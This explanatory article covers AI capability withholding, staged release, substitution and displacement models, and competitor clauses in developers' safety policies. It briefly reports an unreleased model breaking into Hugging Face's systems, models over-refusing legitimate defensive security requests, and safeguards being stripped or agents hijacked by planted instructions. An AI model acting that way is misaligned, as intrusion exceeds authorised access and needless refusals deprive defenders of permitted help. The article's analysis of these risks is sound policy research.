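# Withholding AI capabilities as a safety measure, and whether the risk moves elsewhere

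## What withholding a capability means

Withholding, as a safety measure in artificial intelligence (AI), is a developer's decision not to offer a capability, to offer it late, or to offer it only to some users, in order to prevent harm. For example, a company may leave voice cloning out of its speech product, or give a model that finds software flaws only to a few security teams. People then cannot use the capability to do harm unless they can get it elsewhere. Many developers build similar systems, so someone turned away by one may go to another, perhaps a less careful one. How much harm withholding prevents therefore depends on what alternatives people can get.

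Most withholding aims to prevent misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This definition excludes accidents, which happen when the system malfunctions or a user handles it incompetently. Restrictions can prevent accidents too. For example, an assistant that cannot send email cannot email a confidential file to the wrong person. A fraudster who loses a tool has a reason to look for a replacement, whereas users don't seek out accidents. The risk of an accident can still move elsewhere, because a user who misses the email feature may switch to a rival product that has it.

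### The forms, from earliest to latest

The earliest way a developer can withhold a capability is not to build it. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an application that removed the clothing from photographs of people, as an example of a tool it would be better not to have at all. But a decision not to build binds only the developer who makes it, and some capabilities take few resources to build. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxicity in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program the researchers had made from public data and software. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

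A developer can also build a general model but leave dangerous material out of its training data. An image model that has seen no sexual images is worse at making them. Copies of the model have the same gap unless someone trains them further, whereas a safety filter added to a finished model is often easy to remove. In early versions of one image generator, users could disable the filter by deleting a few lines of code.

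Later still, the developer can leave a modality or a tool out of the product. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, voice or video. A tool is something the model can operate, such as a web browser or a payment system. A company might let its chatbot read photographs but not produce them. Leaving out a modality or tool also shrinks the attack surface, the points where an attacker can send data to a system, get data from it or make it act. This can therefore protect users from third parties as well as prevent misuse by users.

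Giving access only to vetted users leaves the capability intact and limits who has it. This works best with a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, because the provider can monitor, limit or cut off its use. It works poorly with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that websites can take such a model down but nobody can recall the copies. Weights are hard to contain even when only approved users can download them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, says that users can share their credentials or pass the weights on, and that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer opened hosted access.

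The last form is delay. In a staged release, the developer publishes a series of models over time, or gives access to larger and larger groups of users, and studies the effects between stages. In a defender-first window, selected defenders, such as software maintainers, get the model before its wider release or before attackers get a substitute. Delay prevents harm only if someone uses the time, for instance to fix the flaws the model finds.

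Safeguards, by contrast, limit harmful use of a model that the developer has already released. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or check accounts for signs of abuse. The capability is still in the product, so a safeguard fails when someone gets around it, which may take only a cleverly worded request. Withholding fails when someone gets the same capability elsewhere, though a refusal can also send people elsewhere. The distinction is not sharp. An account check that excludes known fraudsters is a safeguard, but one that admits only a short list of laboratories withholds the model from everyone else. Anderljung and Hazell do not make this distinction and treat filters, user checks and changes to training all as interventions on capabilities.

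All of these measures also hinder some good uses, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose that decision-makers estimate how the total harm from misuses compares with the total value of uses, and how much more a restriction reduces the harm than the value. They concede that restrictions on capabilities tend to be blunt. A request for the best ways to break into a computer network may come from a criminal or from the staff who defend it, and a developer who removes the capability removes it for both.

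### Substitutes, displacement and marginal risk

A substitute is another model, tool or method that serves a given user's purpose well enough to replace the withheld one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assesses substitutes for a specified capability over a specified period, so one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Opportunistic misusers take whatever is easy to reach, while sophisticated ones have the skill and money to seek out a substitute.

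Criminologists call it displacement when harmful activity moves to another provider, method, place or time because someone has restricted one route. For example, a supermarket locks its razor blades in a cabinet, and shoplifters start taking them from the pharmacy across the road. The supermarket's losses fall, and its manager may reasonably call the cabinet a success. But razor blade theft across the town may have fallen a great deal, a little or not at all, and nobody can tell which from the supermarket's records alone.

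People debating whether to release a model discuss the same problem in terms of marginal risk: the risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline, such as the models already available. If equivalent models are already free to download, releasing another adds little risk, and withholding it prevents little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for assessing marginal risk and concludes that the research of the time was insufficient to measure it for open models. Another weakness of the method, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, is that many small additions can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each looked acceptable against the baseline set by the previous ones.

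### Two questions

Withholding a capability can make the developer's own system and its users safer without lowering total harm in the world. Suppose that fraudsters make 100 attempts a month with a company's voice-cloning service, and that the company's account checks stop 40 of them, so 60 succeed. If the company removes voice cloning, its service no longer contributes to any fraud. But if the fraudsters make 70 of those attempts with a free program that has no account checks, and all 70 succeed, total fraud rises from 60 to 70. If they move only 50 of the attempts to the free program, the total falls to 50.

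A developer can usually answer the first question from its own records. The second depends on other people's products and on the choices of people who hide what they do. Some safety policies still take the second question into account, by allowing the developer to relax a precaution once a competitor has released a comparable system without that precaution.

### GPT-2 and later practice

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training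 code and the dataset, and published a much smaller version. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have cited safety as a reason for keeping AI work secret.

OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability out of the world. It acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model, and argued that its decision would limit how many organisations did so at first and would give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted the term "staged release". The versions came out as follows:

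| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

The criticism was immediate. AI researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt, Axios reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not academics, and had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it, because no vendor can fix convincing fake news. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient,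 2019), Hugh Zhang argued that tools of deception lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as Photoshop did, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it wanted a delay.

Other critics doubted that the delay would last. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) put the cost of training an equivalent model in a month at about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps double that with trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich decided not to publish his version, but at Brown University, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, released theirs before OpenAI released its largest weights. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling did the work with about $50,000 of computing, in line with the earlier estimate.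 They also had to assemble their own copy of the withheld dataset, which was downloaded about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI also had supporters. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, disputed the assumption that access to AI is good in itself. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compared AI with computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders, and concluded that openness probably has weaker security benefits in AI.

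OpenAI used the nine months for research, sharing the larger models with four universities and institutes and monitoring public forums where misusers might gather. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports some talk of misuse on those forums, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and attributes it to press coverage of the announcement. It reports no misuse in progress, but notes that states and sophisticated criminals would be hard to observe. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91 against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI cited that small difference as a reason to release the full model, and accepted that motivated actors could replicate such models anyway.

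This record cannot show whether the delay prevented any harm. Misuse may have appeared rare because OpenAI held the model back, because the text was not yet good enough to be worth misusing, or because the misusers hid what they were doing. The record does show that OpenAI's exclusivity lasted about half a year against a competent group with a moderate budget.

Developers have since withheld more consequential systems. In 2022 OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 only through a hosted service with filters, months before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the surge in fake sexual images of real people mainly to a few open-weight models. In 2026 developers began giving only selected users access to models that can find and exploit software flaws, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

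### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on the two questions comes from several fields, and most of it bears on only one of them. Formal models can show what follows if, say, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. They identify which quantities determine the outcome but don't provide their values. Software developers have long removed features to improve security, and measurements of the results show whether a program became harder to attack. These measurements rarely cover what the attackers targeted next.

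Experiments on AI systems have a similar limit. A researcher can test whether a model with filtered training data gives worse answers about pathogens, or whether an agent with fewer tools is harder to hijack, while holding everything else constant. But because these experiments test models, not people, they cannot show how many real misusers would have given up and how many would have opened another website.

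The record of actual releases includes real misusers and the dates when substitutes appeared. But as GPT-2 illustrates, researchers cannot observe what would have happened if the developer had decided otherwise, and much misuse goes unseen. Studies of crime, medicine and age checks come closest to answering the second question, because researchers in those fields have counted harm both where a restriction applied and where it did not. Their displacement rates cannot simply be applied to AI, though, because burglars and patients face travel, cost and risk when they change their habits, while a person who switches from one AI model to another may face almost none.

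## A model of who is delayed and who switches

How much misuse a developer prevents by withholding a capability depends on how many misusers switch to a substitute and how much harm they do with it. Suppose that N people would misuse the capability and that each would cause harm h, for a total of N × h. When the developer withholds it, a share s of them, the switching share, moves to a substitute, and the rest give up. Each switcher then causes r times the original harm. The harm that remains is N × h × s × r, so withholding has prevented:

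N × h × (1 − s × r)

| Switching share (s) | Harm per switcher, relative to before (r) | Harm that remains | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 108% | −8% |

In the last case, withholding raises total harm by 8%. This can happen only if r is greater than 1, because s cannot exceed 1. The fewer people switch, the larger r must be. The break-even value is 1.11 when 90% switch and 2.5 when 40% do. A critic who shows that every misuser will move to an equally harmful substitute has shown that withholding is useless against misuse, but not that it increases harm. Withholding does increase harm in the earlier voice-cloning example, where s is 0.7 and r is 1.67 because the free program lacks account checks.

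Criminologists make a similar distinction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls displacement "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm than the crime it replaced, and "malign" when it makes matters worse. In its example of benign displacement, crime falls by 100 offences in the area where police intervened and rises by 50 in a comparison area, a net reduction of 50. The formula omits diffusion of benefits, in which harm also falls where nobody intervened.

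The value of r depends on both the substitute's power and its safeguards, which can have opposite effects. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government testing centre CAISI scored it at 21% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals, although it did refuse most openly malicious requests. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards. CAISI tested the models and not people trying to misuse them, so r cannot be calculated from its scores.

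The switching share is similar to what economists call the diversion ratio, which measures how demand moves between products when one becomes unavailable or changes in price. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for such movements in three months of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of language models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of rivals such as GPT-4o showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly attracted heavy use without visibly reducing demand for other cheap, fast models. Similar products can therefore be poor substitutes in practice, and we cannot infer s by comparing test scores. However, all four popular apps that Fradkin examined used a mix of models, so many of their users already had an alternative. These users were mostly programmers and people chatting with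 fictional characters, and they were responding to new models rather than withdrawn ones, so misusers who lose a tool may behave differently.

### Legitimate users and lost defence

The formula counts only misusers. Legitimate users may also switch providers when a developer withholds a capability, and the new provider may protect them less well. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative sends users to unofficial tools and offshore providers, where nobody can audit their activity. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns bans by employers, and some of the 69% only suspected such use, so it supports the direction of his argument but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Gomes also expects a monitored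 service with subsidised access to keep more activity in view, except among people determined to evade oversight.

The substitute can be weaker in ways a user does not notice. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 agents by planting instructions in the emails and documents they read. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. With attacks developed specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones. A company that switched its email assistant from one of those American models to GLM-5.2 might therefore take on more risk, although CAISI ran the tailored attacks in only one scenario.

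Switching also takes time. In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian software developers with Austrian and French ones, using the activity of more than 8,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose over the same period. The study found no similar drop in other measures of output or among developers who listed no organisation. These developers were also regaining access to the same product, and adjusting to a different one may take longer.

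Defenders are a special group of legitimate users because other people become less safe when defenders lose a tool. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students typed while defending live computer systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack. Students who said they had permission met more refusals (21.8%, against 11.6% for the rest), possibly because attackers make the same claim. The study measured safeguards in released models, where a student could reword a refused request. Defenders without access to a withheld model must instead find a substitute or go without, as Hugging Face's staff had to when hosted models refused to analyse an intrusion in July 2026.

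Adding both terms gives a fuller account:

N × h × (1 − s × r) − M × d − L

Here M is the number of legitimate users who move to a weaker provider, d is the extra harm each can expect there, and L is the harm that defenders would have prevented with the withheld capability. Suppose that misuse would have caused 1,000 units of harm and that s and r are both 0.9, so that withholding prevents 190 units. If 20,000 legitimate users move and each can expect 0.005 units of extra harm, their moving adds 100 units. If defenders would have prevented 120 units with the capability, withholding increases total harm by 30 units, even though it reduces misuse.

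### Who gains from publication

People who study dangerous research have long asked whether defenders or attackers lose more when a developer holds something back. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, lists the factors that decide this. The first two are whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another, and whether they could understand and apply it. The same two factors apply to defenders, along with whether an effective defence exists, how many people would work on it, and how costly it would be to spread.

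Publication helps a middle group of attackers most, because the least capable cannot use what they read and the most capable would have worked it out alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone", and its boundaries depend on what a developer publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Ready-made code also helps people with little skill, and trained weights help those who could not afford to train the model. A developer can therefore reduce misuse by withholding weights, even if the method is public and states can reproduce the model, as long as much of the harm would come from the middle group.

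Shevlane and Dafoe have doubts about openness in AI because some misuse is hard to defend against. A software vendor can usually fix a reported flaw within weeks and distribute the fix automatically. But when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is much harder to change. Detection software helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it or discard the outputs it would catch. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They wrote in 2020, mainly about imitation of people. Models that find software flaws are closer to ordinary computer security, since defenders can fix the flaws they find if they have access and time.

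### Substitutes at random times

Commey uses rates to represent two of these factors: whether people would get the capability anyway and how quickly defenders can put it to use. The formula above treats the switching share as a fixed number, whereas in Commey's model people wait for a substitute, some longer than others. Sophisticated misusers, whom Commey calls adversaries, find an adequate substitute at a random time with rate λS per year. Defenders who are spread across many organisations find one at a random time with rate λD per year. The rates are constant, so someone who has waited a year is no more likely to find a substitute in the next month than someone who has just started looking. The average wait is 1/λ years.

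A group may have several routes to a substitute, such as theft, a leak, a rival's release or training a copy on the original model's answers. If the routes are independent, their rates add. For example, if theft alone would provide a substitute at a rate of 0.2 a year and rivals' releases would provide one at a rate of 0.75 a year, the combined rate is 0.95 a year.

Whether a developer should count rivals' releases is debatable. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should set aside the thought that somebody else will publish soon and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory treats the others' releases as inevitable, each has a reason to release, and together they make the prediction true. Commey's rates can help predict what one developer's decision will change, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe ask what rule all developers should follow.

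The switching share, meaning the share of a group that has found a substitute by time t, is now 1 − e^(−λt), which grows with time. At Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated misusers, λ = 0.95 per year, it reaches 61% after one year and 85% after two.

Proposition 1 measures how much access each group has under restriction. A person who finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, and Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. The discounted value of access from T onwards is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives:

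A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This quantity rises with λ, so under restriction sophisticated misusers have greater discounted access than defenders if and only if λS is greater than λD. In that case, restriction delays defenders more than the misusers it was meant to stop.

Under Proposition 2, if the capability is worth q to a group, immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at a given time t. The factor e^(−λt) is the share of the group that, without release, would still be waiting for a substitute at that time, since release adds nothing for those who already have one. The following table applies both propositions to the baseline values λS = 0.95, λD = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35.

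| | Sophisticated misusers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Share with a substitute after one year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted access under restriction (maximum 2.86) | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Capability that release adds at one year, if q = 1 for both | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Restriction deprives misusers of 27% of the access they would have had from immediate release, and defenders of 33%. This modest gap depends on the capability being equally useful to both groups, but Commey's baseline makes it somewhat more useful to misusers, with q at 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more to the misusers at any date within the first seven months and more to the defenders after that. Two people who accept every number in the model could therefore disagree about whom release favours if one is considering the next quarter and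 the other the next two years.

Other values give very different answers. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λD = 1.5) and sophisticated misusers find them slowly (λS = 0.2), release adds 3.7 times as much to the misusers as to defenders at one year. If misusers find substitutes faster but the capability is five times as useful to them, release can still add more to them than to defenders.

Opportunistic misusers have hardly any routes to a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and e^(−λt) stays close to 1. Restriction therefore withholds almost all of the capability's value from them. The argument that criminals will get the capability anyway may hold for a well-funded gang but not for the much larger number of people who would try fraud or harassment only if a free tool made it easy. Withholding can therefore prevent harm even if every sophisticated misuser already has a substitute.

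### When release does better than control

Proposition 3 asks how quickly sophisticated misusers must find substitutes before broad release becomes better for society than controlled access. For this step Commey assumes that harm rises in proportion to the misusers' capability. Let α be the yearly harm from each unit of that capability, so that α × qS is the yearly harm from sophisticated misusers who have it. Let D be the total by which release would fall short of control if those misusers could never find a substitute. D combines everything else in the comparison, including opportunistic misuse, the gains to defenders and ordinary users, and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. The threshold is then:

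λS* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ), where θ = ρ × D / (α × qS)

θ is that shortfall as a fraction of the most harm that control could prevent among sophisticated misusers. If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better once the average wait for a substitute is shorter than 2.9 years. If θ is 0.8, the wait must be shorter than about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and control is better however quickly the misusers find substitutes. If θ is zero or less, release is at least as good even when the misusers have no substitutes.

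In this model, faster substitution makes control less effective, because control then prevents less of the sophisticated misuse. It does not make release safer, because release would still add the same amount of opportunistic misuse. Quick substitution by adversaries is therefore not enough to justify release. In Proposition 4, the protection provided by many independent defenders, who cover different programs, languages and countries, lowers the threshold, but only if those defenders use the model.

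Commey assumes that sophisticated misusers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model without effort. In the baseline case, the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they also reduce the defenders' effectiveness by 13%. Safeguards that experts can remove can therefore still be worthwhile if opportunists would otherwise do enough harm.

### Whether defenders get a head start

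Suppose that a defender-first window ends in public release after a time τ. The selected defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they have protection in place before sophisticated misusers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, Proposition 5 gives the probability of this:

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders win a race with no time limit. The second part allows for the date of public release. At the baseline rate of μ = 2.5, defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year window gives them a 70% chance of success. Extending the window to two years raises that chance only to 72%, because most races are over within the first year.

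Even a long window can give defenders little chance of a head start. Suppose that defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and sophisticated misusers need three months (λS = 4). A one-year window then gives defenders a head start with a probability of about 11%, and even a permanent window could not raise that above one in nine. Announcing a longer window would therefore achieve little, and the developer would do better to help defenders install fixes faster.

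*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same policy and is more favourable to it. It models attackers and defenders racing over individual software flaws in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an attack. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The paper's estimates imply that, with equal access to Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average and a defender about ten. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve, so early access lets the typical defender finish first. Giving both sides better AI at once makes both faster, and attacks in the modelled race became more frequent as the shared AI improved.

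In the researchers' main calculation, the best window is 24 weeks. That number depends heavily on their choices. It halves to 12 weeks if the two sides contest one flaw instead of two, and it also changes with the assumed penalty for delay. Five simulated experts, all versions of the language model GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from published test results.

The larger difference from Commey's model is that Landolt and colleagues' attacker has no other source of the new capability and stays one generation behind until the window closes. At Commey's baseline rate, 35% of sophisticated misusers would have a substitute within 168 days, and at a rate of 4 a year, 84% would. In both models, defenders benefit from being ahead. How long they can stay ahead depends on the lag between comparable AI models, which researchers have measured directly.

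### Four policies compared

Commey's full comparison simulates four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. This version of the model treats large gaps between misusers' and defenders' capabilities as disproportionately harmful. It also includes the wider benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, and a one-time penalty for releasing weights, since nobody can recall them. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access ranks third, and minimal restrictions ranks last by a wide margin. Commey cautions against reading the optimal length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the simulation.

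Commey then varied thirteen inputs together and recorded the best policy at each of 2,048 combinations:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Each share measures how much of a chosen range of assumptions favours a policy, not the probability that the policy is best, so the shares change with the range. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. When he widened them, it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The 43.6% is therefore not evidence that releasing weights is usually right.

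How the best option changes with the simulation's inputs is more informative. The next table shows how often controlled access was best when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range and the other twelve still varied.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated misusers find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
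| Wider benefits of openness | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses under controlled access, such as a breach at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

In Commey's model, opportunistic misuse affected the case for control about three times as much as the speed of substitution did, though part of that difference may reflect the ranges Commey chose. Public argument about withholding often focuses on how soon a rival will catch up. A developer who estimates only that time leaves out an input that can matter more.

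Commey chose all of the baseline values for illustration and did not estimate any of them from data. He lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the time each side needs to obtain a substitute, the time defenders need to turn access into working protection, and the harm from people who could act only if there were an easy public release. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, so it cannot represent a misuser who settles for something half as good, as in the r = 0.5 case in the opening arithmetic.

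Constant rates are a doubtful assumption for a new capability. They imply that some people find a substitute within days, but the first team known to have published a copy of GPT-2 took about half a year. If substitutes usually arrive after such a gap, a short defender-first window is more valuable than Proposition 5 implies.

Commey also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, but a single open-weight release by a rival can supply both on the same day. It then matters which group can put the model to use first. A small hospital, for example, may be unable to run a model that needs dozens of specialised processors, even if the model is free to download. Commey examined such delays after a public release, keeping the other inputs at their baseline values. Immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders put the weights to effective use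 sooner than sophisticated misusers did.

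## The dispute over restraint by one developer alone

Commey's model assumes that rivals release models at a certain rate. Several AI companies have stated in their safety policies what they may do when a rival does so. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published such policies. At least six of them referred to risk relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). These policies share the premise that one developer's caution protects the public only to the extent that other developers are also cautious.

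### What the companies have written

The fullest version of the argument is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

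Anthropic's earlier policy had exceptions to what the company describes as a promise to reduce its own models' risk whatever other developers did. Williams and colleagues show that the versions from October 2024 onwards let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The original 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments.

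When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it also gave feasibility as a reason. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company may be unable to provide such security whether or not its rivals have it.

Some of Anthropic's commitments do not depend on what its rivals do. It will maintain or strengthen its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it will acknowledge if a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision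 to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

Other commitments do depend on rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival with weak protections, which is the most disputed case. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

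OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) deals with safeguards instead of pauses. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with very few, so most of the protection comes from the condition on overall risk.

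Outside this exception, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But OpenAI's safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge what is sufficient, so a rival's release can influence the decision without anyone invoking the exception. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still applying it in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the Astra model Critical for its hacking ability.

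Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 states that certain mitigations have a "social value" that is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It also allows weaker protection against theft for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model because similar ones can already be downloaded. An earlier version of the framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but Google DeepMind removed that line. The company still tests its models for dangerous capability levels and reviews the case for safety before releasing a model that reaches one.

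### Pausing, withholding and weakening

People use the premise about rivals to defend three decisions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Decision | What the argument from rivals has to show |
|---|---|
| Not to pause development | Rivals would continue, and the developer that paused would lose influence or research that makes AI safer |
| Not to withhold a release | Misusers would soon have a substitute that lets them do about as much harm |
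| To weaken safeguards | The same misusers already use a less guarded model, or easily could |

Anthropic's argument is about pausing. Even if it is correct, a developer can keep up in research without releasing every model to the public or removing its filters. Anthropic kept developing models in 2026 while withholding Claude Mythos from general release.

OpenAI, whose policy allows weaker safeguards, paused part of its training in the same year. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra appeared to be close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI used the time to secure its research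 systems and extend its monitoring. That work could make its own training safer even if every rival carried on, so the objection that rivals will continue is much weaker against this kind of pause.

### When weaker safeguards leave misuse unchanged

Whether a change adds risk depends on the baseline. Much of this debate draws on a 2024 framework by Kapoor and colleagues. The analyst starts with a specific threat and describes the risk that exists without the new model, including the risk from ordinary tools such as search engines, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties. Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models at the time added little risk from the automated finding of software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people.

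Other possible baselines are human performance, a developer's previous model and the state of the world at an earlier date. Williams and colleagues regard a competitor's product as an unusual baseline, and doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower safety because another airline had killed more passengers. A baseline fixed at an earlier date cannot get worse. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

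A company that uses a rival as its baseline has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Companies know less about their rivals' models than about their own, and outsiders cannot see some safeguards. Safeguards also cost money, which gives a company a motive to overrate a rival's model and underrate its protections.

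Even if the company gets both judgements right and the two models are equally capable, Williams and colleagues argue that loosening its safeguards would leave misuse unchanged only if misusers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together.

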